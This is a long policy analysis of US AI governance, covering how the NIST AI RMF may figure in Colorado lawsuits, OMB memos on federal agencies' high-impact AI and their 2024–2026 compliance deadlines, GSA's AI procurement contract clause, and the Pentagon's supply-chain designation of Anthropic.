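In Colorado, the AI RMF can now matter mainly through private lawsuits. The 2026 act does not change product liability, consumer protection or anti-discrimination law, and complying with the act is not a defense under any of them.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that two drugs are safe to take together, and the customer ends up in hospital. To win a negligence case, the customer has to show that the pharmacy owed a duty of care and that its failure to meet that duty caused the injury. The customer's lawyer could call an expert to testify that NIST recommends testing such systems before release and tracking incidents, and that the pharmacy did neither. The pharmacy would reply that NIST's guide is voluntary and covers everything from chatbots to credit scoring. A judge would probably let the jury hear both arguments.

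The 2000 case against a South Carolina school district, which Fryc cites, arose from a child's fall on a playground. The disputed evidence included voluntary guidelines, like NIST's, from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission. The court called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative" in defining the standard of care. In the 2012 cruise line case, a federal court in Florida called advisory guidelines admissible "while not conclusive".

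The AI RMF would be harder to use as evidence than a playground guideline. An expert can measure the height of a climbing frame or the depth of the padding under it, but NIST rarely gives AI developers a number to meet, so experts for both sides could plausibly claim that the framework supports them.

None of the decisions that Fryc cites on industry standards supports the claim that courts already use the AI RMF in this way. They date from 1994 to 2021, before NIST published the AI RMF in 2023. The defendants include a school district, a cruise line, two carmakers and a tire company. Fryc cites one AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but only to show that people are suing chatbot companies over defective products.

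The claim is better read as a prediction. It is a reasonable one because the playground reasoning does not depend on the type of product, but a ruling that admits the AI RMF as evidence against an AI company would be much stronger support.

Fryc also writes that following widely adopted standards "can prove dispositive" in most strict liability cases, in which a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. That seems too strong, because the source cited for the majority rule shows only that many states let juries see the standards. In the 107 decisions Hurwitz and Lu examined, compliance almost never settled the matter.

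Courts also consider standards when deciding on punitive damages, the extra money a defendant pays as punishment. Following standards usually helps show good faith, but Fryc lists three cases in which it didn't. General Motors had resisted safer designs for economic reasons, DaimlerChrysler knew of a remaining risk and failed to warn about or fix it, and Uniroyal Goodrich knowingly endangered people.

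The DaimlerChrysler case should worry companies that adopt the AI RMF only on paper. NIST asks them to identify and measure risks and keep records. If the pharmacy had logged its chatbot's mistakes about drug combinations and left the chatbot running without a warning, the customer's lawyer could use the log to prove that the pharmacy knew about them.

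## OMB memos on how federal agencies use AI

Federal agencies have had binding rules on AI risk since 2024. OMB's first memo on the subject, M-24-10, encouraged agencies to draw on the AI RMF but set its own list of required practices. M-25-21, which replaced it in April 2025, doesn't mention the framework. Each memo set a deadline for agencies to apply the required practices to their riskiest AI or stop using it, December 1, 2024 for the first memo and April 3, 2026 for the second. These deadlines offer a way to test whether an order changes more than a voluntary guide does.

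### What changed between the memos

The first memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave agencies about eight months to adopt required practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. An agency that couldn't bring a particular system into compliance in time could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year. OMB's 2025 memo merged the two categories into high-impact AI and allowed 365 days with no extensions, though it exempted pilot projects that meet certain conditions. Both memos exempt the intelligence agencies from the practices.

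| Practice | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, in conditions close to real use | Required, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with a signature accepting the risk |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
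| Operator training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review or appeal | Rights-impacting AI only, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Public feedback | Rights-impacting AI only, from affected communities | All high-impact AI, from users and the public, where appropriate |
| Checks for disparities between demographic groups | Rights-impacting AI only | No separate requirement |
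| Telling people about an adverse decision involving AI | Rights-impacting AI only | Dropped |
| A way to opt out in favor of a human | Rights-impacting AI only, where practicable | Dropped |

OMB's 2025 memo kept most of the list and extended appeals and feedback to more systems. The requirements it dropped mainly protected people outside the agency. For example, if an AI system helped an agency conclude that a benefit claim was fraudulent, the 2024 memo required the agency to notify the claimant and explain how to get in touch. Under the 2025 memo, the claimant may still be entitled to a human review, but the agency doesn't have to mention AI, so the claimant may never learn that AI was involved or know to ask about it.

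OMB also relaxed its standard for using AI. In 2024 it told agencies to use AI only if the benefits "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. In 2025 it instead asked them to describe the benefits and potential harms, and to have a named official accept the risk in writing.

The waiver rules barely changed. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, who may waive a practice for one specific system. The officer must first find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision, and must report it to OMB within thirty days and certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

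The requirements depend on whether a system counts as high-impact. The current test is whether AI output is "the principal basis" for a decision. The 2024 memo already included this narrow test, since it told agencies to ask whether the output was "a principal basis" for a decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) treats the current test as a change from an earlier one that asked whether AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The 2024 memo did use that looser phrase in its list of presumed uses.

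Taking a system off the list became easier. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could do it, after a documented risk assessment of that system, and the officer had to tell OMB within thirty days. Since 2025 any "appropriate agency official" can do it by writing to the chief AI officer, and OMB sees the document only if it asks. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision, with its justification.

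### The first deadline and the inventories

In January 2025, Clare Martorana, then the federal government's chief information officer, published *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), which gave results for the first deadline. By December 16, 2024, two weeks after the deadline, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal or opt out.

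These are high figures for a rule that was less than nine months old, and much higher than any the surveys show for companies. Still, up to a fifth of the covered uses had no assessment after the deadline for agencies to comply or stop. Some of those uses were probably still in development, and OMB had granted some extensions. Martorana does not say how many systems agencies switched off. OMB replaced the memo four months after the deadline, so the longest extensions never ran out.

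Agencies report these facts in AI inventories, public lists of their AI uses. President Trump first ordered the inventories in 2020, and Congress later required them by law. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list individual uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the 2025 edition, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings puts the increase at 69%, which implies a larger 2024 total, probably because agencies added entries after the first count.

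High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 total (445 uses), while the two older categories made up 16.5% (351 uses) in 2024. The drop in share exaggerates any loosening. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, which it attributes to reporting research it had previously left out, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the government technology news site FedScoop. Without NASA, the high-impact share would be about 14%.

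Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 85% kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools that help FBI field offices sort threats. Eight uses that were not flagged in 2024 gained an equivalent label.

Agencies had done better at labeling uses than at putting safeguards in place. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on how the agency was handling the risk. Agencies had started publishing these inventories in January 2026, so the figure mostly shows how much they still had to do, or at least document, before April. Agencies had shown signs of falling behind earlier. They were supposed to publish plans for complying with the memo by September 30, 2025, but FedScoop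 (2025) could find only about 20 plans, and agencies varied widely in how much progress they had made on their high-impact uses.

### April 3, 2026

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the fullest account of the second deadline. Its reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Labor Department gave one of the clearest answers. It reported that it had no non-compliant uses in operation and had paused or discontinued any that fell short, but it didn't name them. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The previous inventory had no risk levels, so outsiders can't tell whether Labor ever considered labeling other uses high-impact.

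Veterans Affairs had far more to do, with 90 high-impact uses in operation, some of which help staff review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams. It filled in nine compliance fields for them. It also took four other uses out of operation, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage of development. Those four are some of the best evidence that the deadline affected what agencies did as well as what they wrote. The paperwork is harder to judge, but Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the department's entries described its risk management in less detail in 2025 than in 2024.

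Other answers didn't quite match the inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished and the monitoring protocols as in progress. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot, and its inventory gave no information about an appeal process for its other two high-impact uses. GSA, the purchasing agency, reported that it had not had to shut anything down, but its inventory didn't sort uses by risk, so outsiders couldn't check this.

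The Environmental Protection Agency decided that an AI records management system it had labeled high-impact was not, and its one remaining high-impact use in operation did not yet meet all the requirements. The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, including Microsoft's Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Energy Department's change seems reasonable to the extent that staff use an office assistant for drafting and searching, because those uses don't decide anything about people's rights or safety. A changed label alone doesn't show that an agency is avoiding the rules, since reclassification can correct an overcautious first label.

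The Energy Department also had one of the few waivers, which excuses Los Alamos National Laboratory from the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The inventory lists the tool as not high-impact, in which case no review was required. OMB's definition of an agency also excludes contractor-run defense laboratories such as Los Alamos. The department may therefore have applied the procedure to a system that didn't need it.

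The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security (DHS) neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Health and Human Services had the longest inventory in the government, and Justice and DHS run many of the systems that can lead to arrest or deportation. Parts of the Justice Department had earlier said their assessments were still in progress, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than fifty days, but it had also had a year's notice, and much of the list dated from 2024.

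FedScoop reported no penalty for any of the five, and no case of OMB ordering an agency to switch off a system. As far as the public record shows, agencies made every change at the deadline by their own choice.

### One license plate reader

A license plate scanning tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, shows how the procedure works and at what point an agency can exit it. The tool, License Plate Capture and Analysis, helps investigators spot vehicle movements they might otherwise miss. DHS lists it as operational since September 2025.

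OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of AI use are high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision. One of them is tracking private vehicles over time in public places for law enforcement. ICE could have exited the procedure at the classification step by arguing that the license plate data only informs investigators, who make the decisions themselves.

DHS made that sort of argument often. In January 2026 it had 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that it had determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to extract information for deportation officers from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE only outputs standardized address data and that this data isn't a principal basis for any decision. ICE nevertheless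 labeled the license plate tool high-impact, so the full list of practices applied.

ICE then had to test the tool and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, data quality, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil liberties, with a schedule for reassessment. In early 2026 the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the impact assessment and the independent evaluation were still under way. DHS had not developed a suitable fail-safe, and operator training was unfinished. ICE had therefore been using the tool for months without completing the checks, which OMB's one-year grace period arguably allowed.

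Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment and point out gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. OMB gives the reviewer no veto, so the official can accept the risk despite a critical review.

If one of the practices had been unworkable, the DHS chief AI officer could have waived it for this tool. Few agencies grant waivers, and some have promised to be strict about them. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. A waiver also leaves more documentation than any other way of avoiding a practice, including a report to OMB and a yearly renewal. An agency can avoid a practice more easily by changing the tool's label.

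**Reclassification.** Officials can reconsider a system's label at any time. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS, had relabeled a traveler identity app without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had previously published. The changes appeared in the update that DHS finally posted in July. In the same update, DHS did explain one downgrade, of a visa database that officers search with facial recognition, saying the results aren't a principal basis for any decision.

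The July inventory changed the status of ICE's license plate tool from operational back to pilot without giving a reason. It also removed the tool's risk management entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the risk management practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People who may encounter the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The published entry doesn't show whether ICE met these conditions. ICE may have cut back its use of the tool. If it didn't, a system that had been operating for about ten months avoided the deadline through a change of status.

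### What happened after the deadline

By the July update, DHS had generally filled in the risk sections for its more than fifty high-impact uses, three months late. It reclassified one system as high-impact, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine, but marked the appeal process "not applicable." It also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in operation since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

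DHS also retired four uses, three of them high-impact. One was a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. Another was ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The third, an ICE tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés, had lasted only a few months.

The reasons for these shutdowns aren't public, so it's unclear whether the memo caused them. The timing fits that explanation, and in January the résumé tool still lacked its testing, impact assessment and independent review. But Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended, in which case the agency might have dropped it anyway. The Coast Guard's retirement of a rescue tool might even reduce safety.

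The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the DHS inventory in February 2026 and found the required information there. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports this finding and adds that the entries reveal little about how well the enforcement tools perform. By October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) had argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had missed even the administration's minimal standards. Both judgments can be right if an auditor checks whether a field has an entry and a critic checks whether the entry tells the public anything, since "In-progress" fills the field without informing the public.

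GAO (2026) also compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and concluded that further direction from OMB could help agencies protect sensitive data.

Other agencies have since narrowed the rules through interpretation. OMB presumes that AI used for hiring and pre-employment screening for federal jobs is high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that the AI's output isn't the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the result. OPM's chief information officer wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious", according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy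 & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that tools that summarize and recommend candidates will probably weigh heavily on who gets hired.

OPM's argument depends on how carefully officials review the AI's recommendations. An official with five applicants may well check the reasoning behind each recommendation, but one with five hundred and only an afternoon will probably accept most of them, which makes the AI the principal basis for the decisions in practice. Staff cuts make this more likely. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an Agriculture Department IT official had described human oversight as "untenable". The remark wasn't about OPM's hiring advice, but it raises the same difficulty.

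DHS also rewrote its own policy. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer may waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told reporters for FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." His objection is strongest for the bans, such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance, because they are DHS's own and OMB's memo has no equivalent. The waiver power may add little for the practices OMB requires. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so to waive one of those practices DHS should still have to assess the system, write down its reasons and report to OMB.

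### Agreement between administrations

Anex-Ries argues that the similarity of the two memos indicates broad support for guardrails and that agencies had effectively been working on the practices since March 2024. The second Trump administration kept most of the required practices, even though it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and could easily have dropped them. Companies that sell to agencies can also plan around a rule that has survived a change of president.

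However, both administrations left agencies to classify their own systems, and complaints about this predate the 2025 memo. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, written about the 2024 inventory, objected that the department defined the effects of its tools too narrowly, which reduced internal scrutiny. Friedler thinks "principal basis" makes little technical sense because the riskiest systems usually inform a person who then decides. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. That test would presumably cover ELITE and most of the hiring tools OPM wants to exempt. It would also cover many trivial tools, and agencies with few AI staff would have to assess them all.

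Self-classification appears to have weakened the rules without making them meaningless. Across the government, agencies' inventories listed 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Even if all 110 determinations were wrong, most of the uses in these two groups would still be labeled correctly. However, DHS alone reported 46 such determinations in January, many at ICE and Customs and Border Protection, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. The counts also exclude any use that an agency didn't list.

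The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventories of its AI uses from 2021 through 2024, according to a GAO finding reported in MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, none of them high-impact. In September, the agency's inspector general reported that SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic relief loans. SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for fraud prevention.

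According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraud against government services, so the managers seem to have needed at least a written reason. They might also have claimed the pilot exemption, but that requires the chief AI officer's certification.

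This is a rare case of someone outside the chain of command publicly contradicting an agency's classification. But the inspector general can only recommend changes. SBA accepted all six recommendations, and the inspector general will close them once it receives evidence that SBA has carried them out. The recommendation on classification is to improve the process for identifying high-impact uses, which SBA could do without reclassifying the fraud pilot.

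## AI purchasing: how OMB memos reached the contract

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, and officials can't run required tests on a system if the seller refuses access. OMB has therefore issued separate memos telling agencies what to demand when they buy AI. GSA, the purchasing agency, turned parts of those memos into a contract clause, 552.239-7001 in its purchasing regulation (the GSAR). GSA's contracting officers had to start using the clause on October 19, 2026. A company that signs a contract containing it takes on duties that began as instructions to officials.

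### From memo to clause

OMB published its first memo on buying AI, M-24-18, in the fall of 2024. It told agencies to negotiate for the information they would need to manage a system's risks, and it applied to solicitations (invitations to bid) issued from March 23, 2025. The new administration replaced it with M-25-22 on April 3, 2025. Because M-24-18 governed new solicitations for only eleven days, it could have had much influence on only a few contracts.

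The terms of M-25-22 began to apply about six months after OMB issued it. The memo directed agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and to avoid depending on a single vendor. It also set a policy to "maximize" the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. OMB left the contract language to the agencies.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two "unbiased AI principles" for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Models should answer factual questions truthfully, and they should not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas", for which the order's example was diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies had to write both principles into their contracts. If they ended a contract because the vendor broke the principles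 and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, they also had to charge the vendor for removing its model. OMB's M-26-04, from December 2025, told agencies how to do this and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. GSA released its draft clause on March 6.

The link between these documents and the clause is unusually well documented. In its March draft, GSA cited M-25-22 in the definition of American AI, copied the two principles almost word for word from the order, and required vendors to provide whatever an agency needed for the impact assessments that had to be done under OMB's memo on AI use. The draft would also have obliged contractors, when asked, to carry out "to the maximum extent possible" any OMB directive on AI issued during the contract. A future memo addressed to officials could then have applied to vendors without a contract amendment.

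GSA chose to put the clause in the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which the whole government buys commercial products. When GSA published the June draft, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected the finished clause to apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts.

### Three versions of the clause

GSA rewrote the clause twice after companies objected, once in June and again for the final text, which it released on September 28.

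| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-made AI | Only American systems, with no foreign components | "Maximize" models run by US companies free of foreign control | Foreign-control terms remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Government's license | Any lawful government purpose, and no refusals based on the vendor's own policies | Only the work defined in the contract | Apparently as in June |
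| Unbiased AI | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Both principles, without the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion | "Reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers |
| Notices | 72 hours for security incidents, seven days for changes that weaken guardrails or increase bias | 72 hours for incidents | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause, seven days for harmful changes |
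| Suppliers | The contractor answers for all of them, with no cap on removal costs | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier, and a cap | Terms only for suppliers that handle government data, and a cap of 25% of the order |

OMB had asked agencies to favor American-made AI, and GSA's March draft turned that preference into a ban on foreign AI. The draft defined "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States", although Crowell & Moring write that it left the term undefined. The definition gave little help to a company whose American model relied on a foreign software library. In June GSA returned to OMB's verb, "maximize", and allowed incidental foreign components that posed no security risk.

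The final text treats open models differently depending on how much the developer publishes. Under the definitions in Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a fully open model's architecture, parameters, code and training data are all public, while an open-weight model's parameters are public but its training code and data are not. Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down to suppliers of fully open models, but open-weight models get no such exception. GSA may have reasoned that outsiders can inspect a fully open model for tampering, while the parameters alone reveal much less. Few leading developers publish their training data, so the exception will probably help open-source software more than open models.

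The license in the March draft gave the government the right to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though vendors wouldn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Apparently, a vendor could have kept refusals trained into a model but would have had to switch off the filters around it. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) likewise found that the term would affect "filters or other guardrails at the inference level", which operate while the model is answering.

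By June GSA had limited the license to the purposes in the contract and the product's commercially available features. PSC (2026), a trade group for federal contractors, welcomed the change. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the fullest press account of the final text, lists no further change to the license. The clause still overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, as Wiley notes.

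**Unbiased AI.** The final text no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that, when users ask for facts or analysis, it will "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The LLM must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Nearly all of this wording comes from the order's truthfulness principle, but GSA cut "historical" before "accuracy".

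The March draft had asked only for "commercial efforts", so GSA changed the goal more than the amount of effort. A vendor can show what it did to make a model accurate by producing its test results and training methods. Showing that a model is free of ideology is much harder when the buyer decides what counts as ideology. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of the old requirement, which she called unworkable "both technically and contractually".

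Some of the political content remains. GSA cut the list of unbiased AI principles, but contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to them on request. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doesn't object to testing for bias but says she doesn't know what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though with fewer grounds than before. That seems right to me, because the final text lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", so an official no longer needs a finding of bias to apply pressure. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance issues.

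**Notices.** In March GSA told contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours. It took the definition of an incident from the federal information security law, which covers threats to information and computer systems, such as break-ins and leaks. That definition does not clearly cover a chatbot giving a veteran dangerous medical advice. The final clause sets a 72-hour deadline for telling the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. The Pentagon's older cybersecurity clause also uses 72 hours, so the number is weak evidence of where GSA got it.

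A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change to the model that makes outputs more biased, weakens safety guardrails, or reduces accuracy or capability. Because the notice can come after the change, an agency could use a weakened model for a week without knowing. The March draft also told contractors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies access to a new model before retiring the old one, for at least thirty days for a major version and fifteen for a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the final clause still combines notice with access to the new model and testing by the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy this in their own contracts. This is only a mention in a blog post, but a purchasing rule could plausibly spread this way to companies that never sell to the government.

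Suppose a ten-person reseller sells the Labor Department a chatbot that runs on a large developer's model. Under the March draft, the reseller would have been responsible for the developer's compliance with the clause, even though the developer had signed nothing with GSA. The software trade group BSA objected that contractors have no way to "flow up" requirements to the companies that build the models.

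In June, GSA responded by proposing to sort suppliers into four roles, such as developer and system operator, each with its own companion clause. The reseller would have had to work out which roles its suppliers filled. Companies disliked this too. Nvidia wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA more or less adopted that principle in the final text. If the developer hosts the model and receives the department's prompts, the reseller must pass the terms on to it. If the reseller runs an open-weight model on its own servers and the developer never sees the data, the developer has no duties under the clause.

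The reseller remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use "best efforts" to vet its suppliers and be able to prove that it did, with suppliers' attestations and records of its checks. If the department ends a $400,000 order for cause, the reseller can owe at most $100,000 toward removing the chatbot. In March, the clause included neither a cap nor a chance to fix the problem first. GSA added both in June. Lawyers described this as a concession to industry, but the president's order had already promised vendors a reasonable period to fix problems, which GSA had left out in March.

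### What a class deviation is

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, an authorized departure from its own purchasing regulation that covers a whole category of contracts. It did so through memo RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), which was first issued in January and has since been updated. Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, instructed purchasing staff to follow the deviation text instead of the published regulation.

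The memo's main purpose was to shorten the regulation. An earlier executive order had directed agencies to cut purchasing rules that neither a statute nor an executive order required. Koses allowed staff to add new language in only a few circumstances, including when an executive order or OMB memo required it. The OMB memos therefore gave GSA both ideas and one of the few permitted reasons to add a clause while it was trying to remove them.

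Contracting officers could use the clause as soon as GSA released it and had to use it in solicitations issued from October 19. They may add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which normally means giving the contractor something in return. GSA also planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in a November 6 update. GSA's regulation doesn't bind other departments when they buy under their own contracts, so a department could avoid the clause by not buying through GSA.

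The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product in which the language model is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It doesn't apply to a contractor that uses AI only internally. The June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products "such as a word processor or map navigation system", wording that Congress had used in a 2022 law, but the final text expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. This change matters because office software is probably where most federal employees come across a language model.

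Formal rulemaking would require GSA to publish the proposed text in the Federal Register and take comments on it, and would put the clause in the Code of Federal Regulations. GSA has already taken two rounds of comments, including more than 75 comments in the summer of 2026. It warned in its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that a deviation might come first. But nobody outside the agency had a formal chance to comment on the text GSA adopted, including its categories of open model. GSA doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of its old and new rules, and Koses suggested that people use AI tools to make one.

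A rule would also be harder to undo. A deviation stays in effect until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the regulation, so a new administration could drop the clause as quickly as OMB dropped M-24-18. GSA has set no date for the rulemaking.

### Data, politics and safety

Most of the clause, in both the March draft and the final text, concerns data. The draft banned vendors from training models on government data or using it for marketing. It also required them to keep the data apart from other customers' data, prevent their staff from reading it except where strictly necessary, and delete it when the contract ended. The final text adds a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. A vendor might learn a good deal about a planned investigation from a sudden rise in questions about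 one company, even if no single question revealed it. Tillipman had proposed a similar definition at GSA's July listening session.

The clause's new title fits this emphasis. In March GSA called it "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems", and since June it has been "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems".

The political duties cover factual answers and documents tied to the unbiased AI principles. They take up much less space, although companies and advocacy groups spent much of their energy on them.

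The safety duties are limited. The clearest is the seven-day notice when a change weakens a model's guardrails, but a vendor that never measures its guardrails won't know that they have weakened. The vendor also judges whether a change is material.

Testing is mostly optional for the government, which "reserves the right" to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Under the March draft, the vendor must provide tools that let the agency run its own benchmarks on the live system, and the agency may keep the benchmarks secret. Secrecy stops vendors from tuning a model to the test, but it also makes a bad result harder to challenge.

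No agency has to use this right. The March draft asked vendors, as part of their commercial efforts, to check outputs regularly against verified factual sources, but it set no pass mark for safety and didn't require red-teaming or tests for help with weapons or hacking. OMB's memo on AI use separately requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, and the clause gives them the access to do so. If nobody has labeled an office chatbot high-impact, the two documents together could result in no safety testing beyond what the developer does on its own.

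A purchasing clause can be very detailed when the buyer cares about the subject. GSA specified the file formats agencies could use to export their chat histories, such as JSON or XML, but did not specify a minimum safety test.

### Where NIST appears

The March draft cited the AI RMF once, in a list of documents that vendors must supply on request. The list included system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". Vendors had to provide only existing commercial documentation, so a vendor could have sent the system card (a published description of a model and its tests) that it gives everyone else. It wouldn't have had to adopt NIST's four functions or show an auditor that it had.

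In June GSA drew on the AI RMF differently. Crowell & Moring describe the four supplier roles as aligned with the framework, so NIST's description of roles in AI development would have determined which contract terms applied to each company. That would have given the AI RMF real legal weight, though through its vocabulary rather than its advice. GSA removed the roles from the final text because companies found them unworkable.

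One of the new definitions, the one for open-source components, does rely on NIST. It cites Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Purchasing officials have worked with that document for years, which may be why they could cite it without much argument.

I don't think this is formal adoption of the AI RMF. Nobody seems to have published a count of other AI solicitations that cite the framework, and individual agencies can ask for more than GSA does. The March draft let the parties to an order revise several of its terms, including those on data and on model changes.

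### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can also use its purchasing power against a vendor's own safety limits. Anthropic, then a Pentagon supplier and the developer of the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts its products out of defense work.

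The government argues that it should decide how it uses AI models, because Congress and the courts set the limits on weapons and surveillance, and officials answer to voters in a way that a company doesn't. A commander who depends on a model also needs to know that it will work during an operation, whatever the developer thinks of the operation. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

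Anthropic argued that some lawful uses are still unsafe because current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and because surveillance law doesn't yet account for systems that can assemble scattered records on millions of people. It also argued that the designation was punishment for saying so in public.

Both sides have a point about the contract itself, since a customer can refuse terms it dislikes and a seller can limit the uses it offers. If the Pentagon had bought a different model instead, there would have been little to take to court. The harder question is whether it could also treat a vendor as a threat for insisting on limits.

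The courts have ruled differently under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation two to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

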